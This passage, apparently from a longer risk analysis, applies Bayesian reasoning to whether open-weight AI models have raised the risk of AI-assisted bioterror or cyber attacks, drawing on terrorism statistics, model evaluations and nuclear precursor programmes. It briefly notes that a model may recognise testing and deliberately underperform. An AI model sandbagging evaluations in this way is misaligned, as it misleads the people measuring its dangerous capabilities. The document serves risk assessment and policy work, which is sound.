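
If attacks cluster, quiet years are weaker evidence even against a surge. The Poisson formula assumes that attacks are independent, but past attacks came in bursts from a few groups. Suppose that attacks average one a year but come in short campaigns of five, with a campaign starting on average once every five years. The chance of two quiet years is then exp(−0.4), or 67%, instead of 13.5%, and the person with a 10% belief in a surge should lower it only to about 7%. The quiet record therefore counts more strongly against a surge by many separate loners than against one by a few persistent groups. People who worry about open models mostly have loners in mind, and independence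 is a more reasonable assumption for loners unless they imitate one another.

### Adding the quiet years to a longer record

So far each calculation has compared two fixed rates. Somebody with no particular rates in mind can treat the rate itself as unknown and spread their belief over all its possible values. The usual tool is the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, a and b. The curve's height at rate r is proportional to

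r^(a−1) × exp(−br)

and its mean is a/b. The probability of seeing k attacks in T years is proportional to r^k × exp(−rT). Multiplying the two, as Bayes' rule requires, gives another gamma curve, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. To update, we just add the number of attacks to a and the number of years to b.

We also need a starting curve, or prior. People who want the estimate to depend mostly on the data often choose the Jeffreys prior, which for this problem has a = 0.5 and b = 0. With one fatal biological attack in 50 years, roughly the record since 1970, a becomes 1.5, b becomes 50, and the mean is 3.0% a year. After two more years without an attack, b is 52 and the mean is 2.9%. The 95% range shrinks from 0.2–9.3% to 0.2–9.0%. The top of the range is more than 40 times the bottom both before and after those two years.

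The choice of prior changes the estimated rate but not the percentage by which two quiet years lower it. A flat prior, with a = 1, gives 4.0% before the quiet years and 3.8% after them. With either prior, the mean is multiplied by 50/52, a fall of just under 4%. The estimated rate depends much more heavily on the prior when there are no past events. No single biological attack by a non-state group killed 1,000 people between 1970 and 2017. From those 48 years, the Jeffreys prior gives a yearly rate of 1.0% and the flat prior gives 2.1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* gives the conflicting results that supposedly neutral priors can produce as a reason to distrust them and to include whatever else is known.

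A deeper problem with the step from 3.0% to 2.9% is that it assumes one rate applied before and after the open release. But the disagreement is about whether the release changed the rate. If it did, the 50 earlier years are evidence about the old rate, and only the two later years bear directly on the new one. Pooling all 52 years assumes that the rate didn't change, so the estimate will be reassuringly low however dangerous the new models are.

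Ignoring the earlier history doesn't work either. With the Jeffreys prior and only two quiet years of data, the mean rate is 0.5/2, or 25% a year, and the 95% range runs from 0.025% a year to more than one attack a year. Having watched for only two years is not a reason to think that fatal biological attacks might now come at 25% a year.

A better method estimates the old rate from history and treats the factor by which the release multiplied it as uncertain. In an invented example, the old rate is 2% a year, and someone thinks there is a 60% chance that open models changed nothing, a 30% chance that they made attacks five times as frequent, and a 10% chance that they made them fifty times as frequent, or one a year.

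| Effect of open models | Belief before | Chance of two quiet years | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (0.02 a year) | 60% | 96% | 69.0% |
| Five times (0.10 a year) | 30% | 82% | 29.4% |
| Fifty times (1 a year) | 10% | 13.5% | 1.6% |

The quiet years nearly eliminate the possibility of an extreme surge but leave the probability of a moderate, fivefold increase almost unchanged. They also cut the average expected rate from 14% a year to 6%, because the surge, though unlikely, had contributed most of that average. The quiet record should therefore considerably reassure somebody who took a surge seriously, but hardly affect somebody who had always worried about a fivefold increase.

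Past attacks can't supply the beliefs in the second column. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses this difficulty for AI catastrophes in general, and calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that teams write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that separate groups of underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs. Insurance offers a precedent, since a US government programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed scenario of a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, though nothing like it has ever happened. This approach would at least make people state their assumptions. But the probabilities would still be judgements, as they are in the expert survey, and a few quiet years could do little to correct them.

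### When a few events do most of the harm

The calculations so far use the number of attacks but not the number of people killed in each. Death tolls make a quiet record harder to interpret because in many kinds of violence they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the largest events are far larger than typical ones.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. For attacks that killed at least ten people, the death tolls were consistent with a power law, in which the probability of a toll of x is proportional to x^(−α). They estimated α at 2.4. On that curve, about one in 25 of these attacks kills 100 people or more, and about one in 630 kills 1,000 or more. Attacks that kill 1,000 or more still account for about 16% of expected deaths from these attacks. An average over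 a short period would probably include none of them and so be too low.

Clauset and Woodard then tested whether a record without a giant attack can rule one out. They removed the attack on New York of 11 September 2001, which they count as 2,749 deaths. The next largest attack in their data killed about 500. From the remaining data they estimated an 11% to 35% chance, depending on the curve they fitted, of at least one attack as large as the one they removed during those 40 years. They got a similar result using only data from before the attack. An analyst in 2000 could have pointed to more than thirty years without a terrorist attack close to that size, but would have been wrong to conclude that one was out of the question.

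They also made a forecast for 2012 to 2021. If the world continued to see about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of another attack on that scale was 19% under the most reassuring of their three curves and 46% under the most alarming. None happened, which was the more likely outcome under every curve, so the result refuted none of them. Even assuming thousands of smaller attacks, a full decade without one on that scale favors the most reassuring curve over the most alarming by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

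The method assumes that attacks are independent and that one unchanging process produces both the small and the large ones. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that some of the responses published alongside the study questioned whether this holds for terrorism. Clauset and Woodard themselves say that nobody should expect it to hold over very long periods. They add that chemical and biological attacks can be very large, but have been so rare at every size that their rarity outweighs their heavy tail.

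War provides a longer record. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) examined whether the data yet support the common belief that the world has become more peaceful since 1945. The data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Clauset defined large wars as the top quarter by battle deaths, or those with at least 26,625. The rate of large wars roughly halved, from about one every 6.2 years up to 1939 to about one every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

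To test whether luck could explain the drop, Clauset simulated many histories in which nothing changed. The simulations kept the real wars' start dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. In 62% of these histories, a stretch of 64 years or more had five or fewer large wars, making it as peaceful as the real one. Clauset then extended the simulations into the future. The quieter pattern would have to last about another 100 years to meet the usual 95% standard for a real change. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

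Large wars have been much more frequent than the attacks people fear from open-weight models, yet confirming that the rate of large wars had halved would still take more than a century and a half. The AI record has a slight advantage because a model's release date fixes the start of the observation window in advance, whereas Clauset's simulations had to allow for historians picking out the peaceful stretch after seeing it. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset puts the wait at 100 to 140 years using only the timing and size of wars. A model that included who fought, where and why might shorten it. Likewise, answering the question about open-weight models within a few years will take more evidence than a count of catastrophes.

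*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, goes further than Clauset and concludes that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". That is an exaggeration, because even a short peace is weak evidence that war has become less common.

### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

In reply to the low-base-rate argument, a defender of open models can likewise point out that a quiet year is always some evidence that the danger is small.

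This is correct. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website of writings on rationality, explains that what we believe now must be a weighted average of what we would believe after seeing an event and what we would believe after not seeing it. If seeing the event would raise our belief, not seeing it must lower our belief, because otherwise the average would be higher than what we believe now.

With the survey's rates, the two changes are very unequal. If we again start with a 50% belief that the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic has gone from 0.3% to 1.5%, such an epidemic within two years should raise that belief to 83%, while two years without one should lower it to 49.4%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results must still average 50%, so the large increase has to be rare if the usual decrease is tiny. Here, the probability of an epidemic is only 1.8%, and the probability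 of none is 98.2%.

The philosopher Elliott Sober uses the likelihood ratio to judge both whether an observation favours a hypothesis and by how much. The slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence" conflates these two questions. Suppose that biologists look for a fossil intermediate between two living species and don't find one. This is evidence against the species sharing an ancestor, because finding the fossil would have been evidence for it. But the evidence is very weak, because few animals leave fossils and people find few of those, so the search would probably have failed either way. Sober therefore reads the slogan charitably, as a claim that absence is typically not *much* evidence. That claim fits large epidemics, but a few quiet years are fairly strong evidence against a surge to one attack a year.

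Small updates from quiet years add up over a long enough period. At the survey's rates, a 50% belief falls to 47% after ten quiet years and to about 35% after fifty. But adding the updates together is valid only if the danger stays the same throughout, and open models keep getting stronger, as Özcan and colleagues point out. At those rates, each new model would need to remain the strongest available for about 190 quiet years to produce a likelihood ratio of 10.

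## When did the observation window begin?

The calculations for two quiet years assumed that an AI-assisted attack could have happened, and come to light, on any day of those years. The longest possible record would start in January 2025, when DeepSeek published the weights of R1. The period in which such an attack could have happened and come to light is much shorter than the time since then, because attackers could only start using R1 once it was released, and it is doubtful whether R1 could have helped them much.

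### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Public test results for the main releases come mostly from OpenAI and from two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues compared its biology skills with those of Chinese rivals (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They also estimated how well gpt-oss would do in the worst case, where an attacker has technical expertise and a budget of at least a million dollars.

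The government bodies focused on hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Weights published | Model | Finding | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Biology: an updated version with web access scored 3 to 5 points below worst-case gpt-oss | Wallace and colleagues |
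| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Biology: level with worst-case gpt-oss on unwritten laboratory know-how | Wallace and colleagues |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Biology: worst case level with OpenAI's closed o3 on outside tests, and below it on all but one of OpenAI's own | Wallace and colleagues |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall: the most capable Chinese model at its release | CAISI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking: on narrow tasks, level with a closed model released five months earlier | AISI |
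| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking: reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average | UK AISI and CAISI |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking: reached step 17 on average, and finished all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten | UK AISI and CAISI |

Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July without the weights. It published the weights on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and nobody could run K3 unobserved before then. K3's hacking skills had clear limits. The Last Ones test has no active defenders, and in a separate test on 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 cases on average.

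There is much less evidence about how well the models of 2026 handle biology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were right. In a blog post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), the molecular biologist Joshua Quick graded several models' answers to one harmless question about preparing clinical samples. The open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% at their highest settings, and Claude Opus 5, a closed model, scored 75%. One question and one judge can't establish much, but the result doesn't suggest that open models are far behind in biology. We can date the arrival of particular hacking skills to within a few months, but the date for biology remains very uncertain.

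### Models too weak to help

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. It had judged that o3 was below this level, and even worst-case gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall. By OpenAI's standard, then, gpt-oss was too weak to begin the observation window, and the Chinese models of the time probably were too. The inference is less certain for the Chinese models, because Wallace and colleagues did not estimate a worst case for them and acknowledge that this understates those models' capabilities. OpenAI also wanted to release gpt-oss, which may have biased its judgment.

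Other results make the models of 2025 look stronger. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. On a virology test described in *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But Wallace and colleagues found that models were far behind experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and a laboratory trial found that models of that period gave novices no significant benefit.

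We can roughly date the change from the release of closed models and the time open models take to match them. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, the first model that it treated as High in biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open models lag by 6 to 12 months. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. If the same lag of 6 to 12 months holds for biology, the first open-weight model at ChatGPT Agent's level appeared between January and July 2026, and none of 2025 counts as exposure.

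### Late adoption and costly hardware

Terrorists take time to adopt new tools. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke write that they usually experiment clumsily, then improve gradually, and only then sharply increase their effective use. Broekaert and Clarke first saw Islamic State supporters using generative AI in 2023, to make propaganda images. The group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan was the first to issue guidance on AI, in June 2025. This was about two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, and the advice was still elementary, such as asking a chatbot for halal business ideas. By April 2026, some supporters were discussing models that run on a person's own computer, which they valued for privacy.

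Supporters usually experiment with AI before their organisation approves it, so official guidance appears after use has begun. The delay before adoption is longest for organised groups. It could be close to zero for lone attackers, whom people worry about most, if they already use chatbots every day.

The largest models are also hard to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, more than most laptops can store. CAISI used rented data-centre chips even to run a compressed version of the smaller GLM-5.2. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and adapting these models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

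The need for expensive hardware is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because people can pay a hosting company by the question. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a hosting company may keep records, so an attacker who uses one gives up some of the secrecy that makes open-weight models worrying. Expensive hardware therefore mainly delays attackers who want both a top model and complete privacy.

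### Time to prepare and time to find out

Even an attacker with a capable model has to do the physical work. Aum Shinrikyo spent years on its weapons, and Montague's estimate assumed that making a virus would take hundreds of days in a laboratory. A model might shorten the work by preventing mistakes, but it can't make cells grow faster or deliveries arrive sooner. Hacking takes much less preparation because a model can do the work itself. Preparation time also matters less for someone who has already spent years on a biological project and lacks only one piece of knowledge.

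Discovery can take longer still. After the Rajneeshee cult's salad-bar attack in 1984, health officials at first blamed restaurant workers' hygiene. Investigators established that the outbreak was deliberate only about a year later, after the cult's leader publicly accused some of its members. The US Justice Department did not name Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters until August 2008, almost seven years after the attacks, and Ivins had died before any trial.

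How much time to subtract for the delay before an attack or plot becomes known depends on the claim. An attack that kills thousands would be obvious within days or weeks, so the claim that no such attack has happened needs only a small correction. The claim that nobody has used an open-weight model in an attack or a plot needs a much larger one. Broekaert and Clarke attribute the small number of documented AI-assisted plots to limited visibility, since many foiled plots never become public and researchers rarely see the full details of an investigation.

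### Two years that shrink to three months

Suppose that 2025 and 2026 pass without an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack. The example below uses the earliest date estimated above for a capable open-weight model and assumes fairly short delays after that.

| Step | Months subtracted | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time, January 2025 to December 2026 | | 24 |
| The first open-weight model capable enough to help arrives in January 2026 | 12 | 12 |
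| An attacker starts to use it | 3 | 9 |
| The attacker prepares | 5 | 4 |
| Investigators recognise the attack as deliberate | 1 | 3 |

Only an attack between September and November 2026 could have both happened and come to light. These three months replace calendar time in the formula for quiet periods, because the model could not have changed what anyone saw during the other 21 months. The likelihood ratio against a surge to one attack a year is then about 1.3, compared with 7.3 for two full years. Someone who had given the surge a 10% chance should now give it 8%, instead of the 1.5% that two full years would justify. The rule of three excludes only rates above 12 attacks a year, or one a month. For the experts' smaller increase, from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, the ratio is 1.003, so the quiet period is almost no evidence against it.

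Real attackers would not all need the same time to prepare. If a quarter of them were already prepared and lacked only what the model supplied, their exposure would be 11 months, and the average for the whole group would rise from three months to five. The ratio against the surge would then be about 1.5.

The date of the first capable model makes a much bigger difference. If R1 was good enough in January 2025, we subtract only the nine months of later delays, which leaves 15 months of exposure and a ratio of about 3.5. If no model before Kimi K3 was good enough, the same delays last into 2027, so there has been no exposure yet.

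### Can the clock restart with every model?

This uncertainty lets people who fear open models dismiss any year without an attack by saying that last year's models were too weak and that the danger began with the newest one. There would always be a newer model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than three weeks after Moonshot published K3's weights, and held back its own weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The American company Reflection AI released its first open-weight model in November, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If adoption and preparation take eight months, each model is followed by a stronger one before its own exposure has begun, and no quiet period could ever count as evidence of safety.

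The observation window should be tied to a level of ability rather than to a particular model. It begins when the first downloadable model reaches that level and continues through every later release, because nobody can recall a model like gpt-oss, and a stronger model can presumably do whatever gpt-oss could. If 2027 passed without a mass-casualty attack, that would still be evidence about models as capable as gpt-oss, even if everyone had moved on to better ones. The evidence would be weaker if governments had tightened their defences in the meantime, since those defences might explain the lack of attacks.

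A stronger model can start a new observation window, but only for abilities that earlier models lacked. Someone who warned in 2025 that R1 was dangerous, and who now wants to count only from K3's release, has to either withdraw the warning about R1 or explain why the quiet period since then does not weaken it.

Both sides would have to agree on a threshold before anyone knows which models pass it, because after a quiet year each would be tempted to pick the threshold that suited it. For hacking, if the threshold is a single complete run of The Last Ones, K3 met it, and the observation window began no later than 27 July 2026. But K3 did not meet the threshold if it is full control of the target program in the test with 41 flaws.

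In biology, a score on a knowledge test would be the wrong threshold for starting the observation window. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares several generations of closed models and finds that they give people much information and substantial help with design. In one trial, help from a 2025 model nearly doubled raw scores for written protocols. However, the measured uplift for the whole path to a weapon is low and uncertain, and does not rise steadily from one model to the next. Starting the window at a test score would give defenders of open models a longer quiet record, but that record would mostly show that high scores are not enough to cause attacks.

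The threshold should be numerical and close to OpenAI's definition of High, which concerns what novices can do. For example, the two sides could agree that the window begins with the first open-weight model that at least doubles the share of novices who complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks, compared with internet access alone. They would have to fix the tasks, the time allowed and the size of the trial beforehand. Since a model may help trained biologists sooner than beginners, biologists would need a separate trial and a separate window.

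No such standard exists yet. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, and NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, already runs every model under identical settings, which a fair comparison over several years would require. But a model may recognise that it is being tested and underperform, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes, and the observation window would then start too late.

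Researchers could still run the trial on R1 today because its original weights remain available unchanged, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model. They could then find out whether the observation window should have started in January 2025.

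## Why might warning signs appear when attacks do not?

Someone who downloads a capable model in spring 2026 to plan an attack could still be struggling in a home laboratory in December. A count of attacks would not include this person, because nobody has died. But by then they have probably searched for methods, bought equipment and perhaps hinted at the plan to a friend. Warning signs therefore appear sooner than attacks as well as more often, so they may show up even in a period too short for an attack to occur.

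### From intent to delivery

To carry out an attack with a biological or chemical weapon, a person has to form the intent, research methods, acquire materials, produce the agent and deliver it to the victims. Some people lose interest, fail or get arrested at every stage, so each stage is less common than the one before it.

In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI estimates that of the lone actors who spend at least a month trying to make a virus as a weapon, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. Righetti also examined START's database, which held 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Of these attempts, 263 (45%) succeeded. Among individuals who wanted a biological agent, 10 out of 48 succeeded.

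These success rates are probably too high, because a successful acquisition is easier to notice than a failed one. The database also seems to undercount early-stage plots, because they are harder to notice than attacks. Early stages are surely more common than attacks, so attacks would be a small minority of the database's events if researchers could see both equally well. Instead, attacks and attempted attacks make up nearly half of Binder's count. Righetti found only three "proto-plots", or plots at the earliest stage, and thinks this is too few.

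### How nuclear regulators use near misses

Nuclear regulators face the same problem of rare disasters and have counted precursors for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the origins of its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). In 1978 a review committee urged the agency to analyse precursors as they appeared. After the accident at Three Mile Island the following year, a special inquiry called for a systematic study of what goes wrong in ordinary operation, and the NRC set up the programme in response.

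Federal rules require nuclear power plants to report certain failures. Reviewers at a national laboratory screen the reports and discard about 85% of them. For the rest, analysts estimate how likely the failure was to lead to reactor core damage, often with a computer model of the plant. If a backup generator was out of order for three months, for example, they work out how much this raised the chance of core damage in that time. If the increase is at least one in a million, the failure counts as a precursor. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

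American nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Reviewers discarded 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth that no plant had reported. Over the decade from 2015, the programme identified 74 precursors while no American reactor suffered core damage, so someone who counted only accidents would have had nothing to study.

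The programme also estimates how much risk each precursor carried. Two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so each carried, on average, nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the others. A year with ten minor failures can therefore be safer than a year with one serious failure. Trends are also hard to confirm, even in records as good as these. Hunter reports that emergency diesel generator failures caused 16 precursors in three years, tying the highest such total in the programme's history, but the ten-year trend was not statistically significant.

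People who count terrorist precursors have no comparable reports, no on-site inspectors, and no engineering model for estimating how likely a suspicious purchase is to lead to mass death. Terrorists also try to hide their preparations, which makes them harder to detect than a broken generator.

### A model of lone attackers

The nearest equivalent to the engineering model is Righetti's model of epidemics that lone attackers cause. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people, and defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model multiplies six quantities:

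1. the number of people with a given education and enough money to try;
2. the share who could make a known virus in a proper laboratory;
3. the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding the police;
4. the share who would try in a given year;
5. the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20%;
6. the average number of deaths in such an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 2.5 million.

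The first four quantities differ by education. In the table, an arrow leads from the value without AI help to the value with it.

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
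| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

"AI help" here means a hypothetical system that passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it must add ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It must also help graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Righetti does not claim that any particular open-weight model would pass.

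In the model, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15% without AI help (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with a median of 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it. Some reviewers disagreed so much about individual inputs that their ranges did not overlap.

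### Counting tries

To count precursors, we need to know how many people try, whether or not they succeed, where trying means at least a month of serious effort. Righetti does not calculate this number, but it can be worked out from the first and last rows of the table. Without AI help, the three groups make 0.045, 0.6 and 2 attempts a year, or about 2.6 in total. With AI help, they make about 5.2.

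This multiplication is valid only if the rate of trying applies to everybody, including people who would fail, and the report is ambiguous on this point. Righetti applies the rate to people who are able to make the virus, but estimates it from whole populations, for instance by comparison with plots to assassinate US presidents. The difference doesn't affect the risk of an epidemic, because people who would fail can't start one, but it greatly affects the number of precursors, because nearly all of the 2.6 tries come from people who would fail. If only those who would succeed tried, the model would produce about one try a century.

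The rate also depends on ability. Righetti gives the PhDs a higher rate partly because they are more likely to succeed, and doubles everyone else's on the assumption that more people would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. In an appendix, Righetti also arrives at a much lower average rate of one person in a billion per year. At that rate, the 20 million graduates would produce one try every 50 years (Righetti writes 25), instead of 0.6 a year. So 2.6 is a generous starting point for anyone who wants to rely on precursors.

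Suppose that it is right, and that investigators detect every try. In two years we would expect 5.2 tries without added danger and 10.4 with it. If m₀ and m₁ stand for these two expected numbers, the likelihood ratio in favour of "no increase" after k tries is

(m₀/m₁)^k × exp(m₁ − m₀)

If investigators see five tries, the ratio is (1/2)⁵ × exp(5.2), or about 5.7. Someone who had given the increase a 50% chance should lower it to 15%. In the same model, two years without an epidemic give a ratio of only 1.02. The reply is strongest here, because people who learn almost nothing from the absence of epidemics can learn a good deal from a complete list of tries. The list could also alarm them, since ten tries would favour the increase about as strongly as five count against it.

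If investigators detect only one attempt in ten, the expected numbers of detected attempts fall to 0.52 without an increase and 1.04 with one. Seeing none then favours "no increase" by a ratio of exp(0.52), or about 1.7 to 1, and a 50% belief in an increase falls to 37%. This is weak evidence, though still much more informative than the absence of an epidemic. If attempts continued at 2.6 a year, a complete record would take about three years on average to favour "no increase" by 10 to 1. A record containing only one attempt in ten would take nearly 30 years.

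### When can a count be trusted?

The detection probability makes the biggest difference to these results, and nobody knows it. Righetti's best evidence concerns ricin, a plant poison. Public sources list about eight American ricin incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some of the experts Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, the public record includes at most 3% of cases. At 3%, two silent years in the example would give a ratio of only 1.2. Police and intelligence agencies may know of many more cases, but American state and local forces have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves, and may choose not to publicise them.

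Detection also takes time. Righetti cites a study in which lone terrorists went an average of 1,900 days, more than five years, between their first preparatory act and their arrest. The gap was over a year for four in five of them, and it averaged 370 days for terrorist groups. Some of the lone terrorists may have done very little for most of that time, and the figures leave out people whom police never caught. Still, if people who start in 2026 are similar, most of them will not appear in any record by the end of 2027.

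Research on how often attackers talk about their plans gives the reply some support. One study found that 76% of lone terrorists leaked something about their plans, although others found that only 21% to 26% revealed specific details. A leak works as a warning only if someone hears it, takes it seriously and reports it. The chance of that depends on the kind of warning sign and on who can see it, such as a chatbot company, a supplier or a friend.

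A count also needs a baseline from before the open releases, collected in the same way. With a good baseline, investigators would not need to know the exact probability of detecting an attempt. If they consistently caught one attempt in ten, a doubling of attempts would double their count, although small numbers would make the doubling hard to distinguish from chance. But a count of plots in which somebody consulted an AI model has no such baseline, because it was necessarily zero before people had chatbots. A rise in that count might only show that plotters have started using chatbots, as other people have.

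Even a good baseline can be misleading if other conditions change. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Police who have read about AI and bioweapons may look harder for such plots and find more of them. AI may also help plotters avoid attention. If attempts doubled while the share that police detected halved, the number of detected plots would stay the same.

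Finally, the ratio of precursors to attacks has to stay roughly stable. If it has taken about a hundred tries to produce one attack, a steady number of tries is reassuring only if that ratio still holds.

### When tries succeed more often

The most serious objection to the reply is that AI could easily change that ratio by making each try more likely to succeed. In Righetti's figures, AI help multiplies the yearly risk of an epidemic by seven but only doubles the number of tries. The remaining factor of 3.5 comes from a higher success rate, which rises from about one epidemic in 1,760 tries to one in 500.

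The doubling of tries is also the most speculative part of the increase. If AI improved people's abilities as Righetti assumes but left their willingness to try unchanged, the inputs in the table would give a yearly risk of about 0.7%, more than four times the risk without AI. The number of tries would stay at 2.6 a year. Even a complete count of tries worldwide would then show no change, so its likelihood ratio would be exactly 1.

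Like the NRC's precursors, the attempts in the model differ greatly in how much risk they carry. Without AI help, biology PhDs make under 2% of the attempts but account for about three-quarters of the risk, and an attempt by any of them occurs only about once in 22 years. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. They thought a disgruntled virologist with AI help was more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same help. If AI adds most of the danger by helping sophisticated attackers, the relevant precursors are almost as hard to count as attacks.

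A defender of the reply can answer that investigators should weigh each try by how close it came to disaster, as the NRC does. If AI makes people more competent, police should start to find more competent plots. This is a good answer in principle, but competent plots are rare. The table below uses Righetti's inputs and assumes that every try is detected for two years. A "competent try" is made by someone who could make the virus in a proper laboratory.

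| Event | Yearly rate without and with AI help | Increase | Seen in two years | Likelihood ratio for "no increase" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any try | 2.6 and 5.2 | 2 times | 5 | 5.7 |
| Competent try | 0.017 and 0.19 | 11 times | 0 | 1.4 |
| Epidemic | 0.0015 and 0.0105 | 7 times | 0 | 1.02 |

AI help increases the number of competent attempts far more than the number of attempts overall, but without it a competent attempt happens only about once in 60 years. Competent attempts are therefore too rare to count over two years, while attempts overall are common enough to count but barely increase as the danger grows.

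The count is still useful despite this objection. Righetti varied science graduates' success in the laboratory and their willingness to try. Raising laboratory success alone to 10% kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising willingness alone to one person in a million kept them below 33,000. Raising both took them above 100,000. So the worst outcomes in the model require many more people to try. In that case, graduates alone would make 20 attempts a year, and two years with no detected attempts would be evidence against such a rise by nearly 50 to 1, even if investigators caught only one attempt in ten. An absence of precursors can therefore rule out a rush of new attackers much sooner than it can rule out a few attackers who have become more capable.

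Researchers can measure part of the success rate per attempt without waiting for an attack. In the laboratory trial with models from mid-2025, 153 novices attempted harmless biology tasks, some with a model and some with only the internet. Only 5% to 7% of either group completed the three core tasks, according to Transformer. This is some reason to think that models of that generation had not changed the success rate for novices. The trial did not test trained biologists or the models of 2026.

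### What Aum Shinrikyo's preparations revealed

Aum Shinrikyo is a good historical test of the reply, because it prepared for years before its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological programme the most extensive ever uncovered outside a government. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. It bought a Russian military helicopter, chemicals through front companies, and a remote sheep station in Australia, where it tested nerve agent on sheep. It also built a chemical plant at its compound near Mount Fuji, intending to make sarin in large quantities.

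The cult also made many attempts before Tokyo. Bleek concludes that repeated failures with biological agents did not deter it. Zanders (2016) reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that in March 1994 the cult tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group with sarin, but the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers. The deadly attack in Matsumoto followed on 27 June. As we would expect if the reply is right, there were far more precursors than successful attacks.

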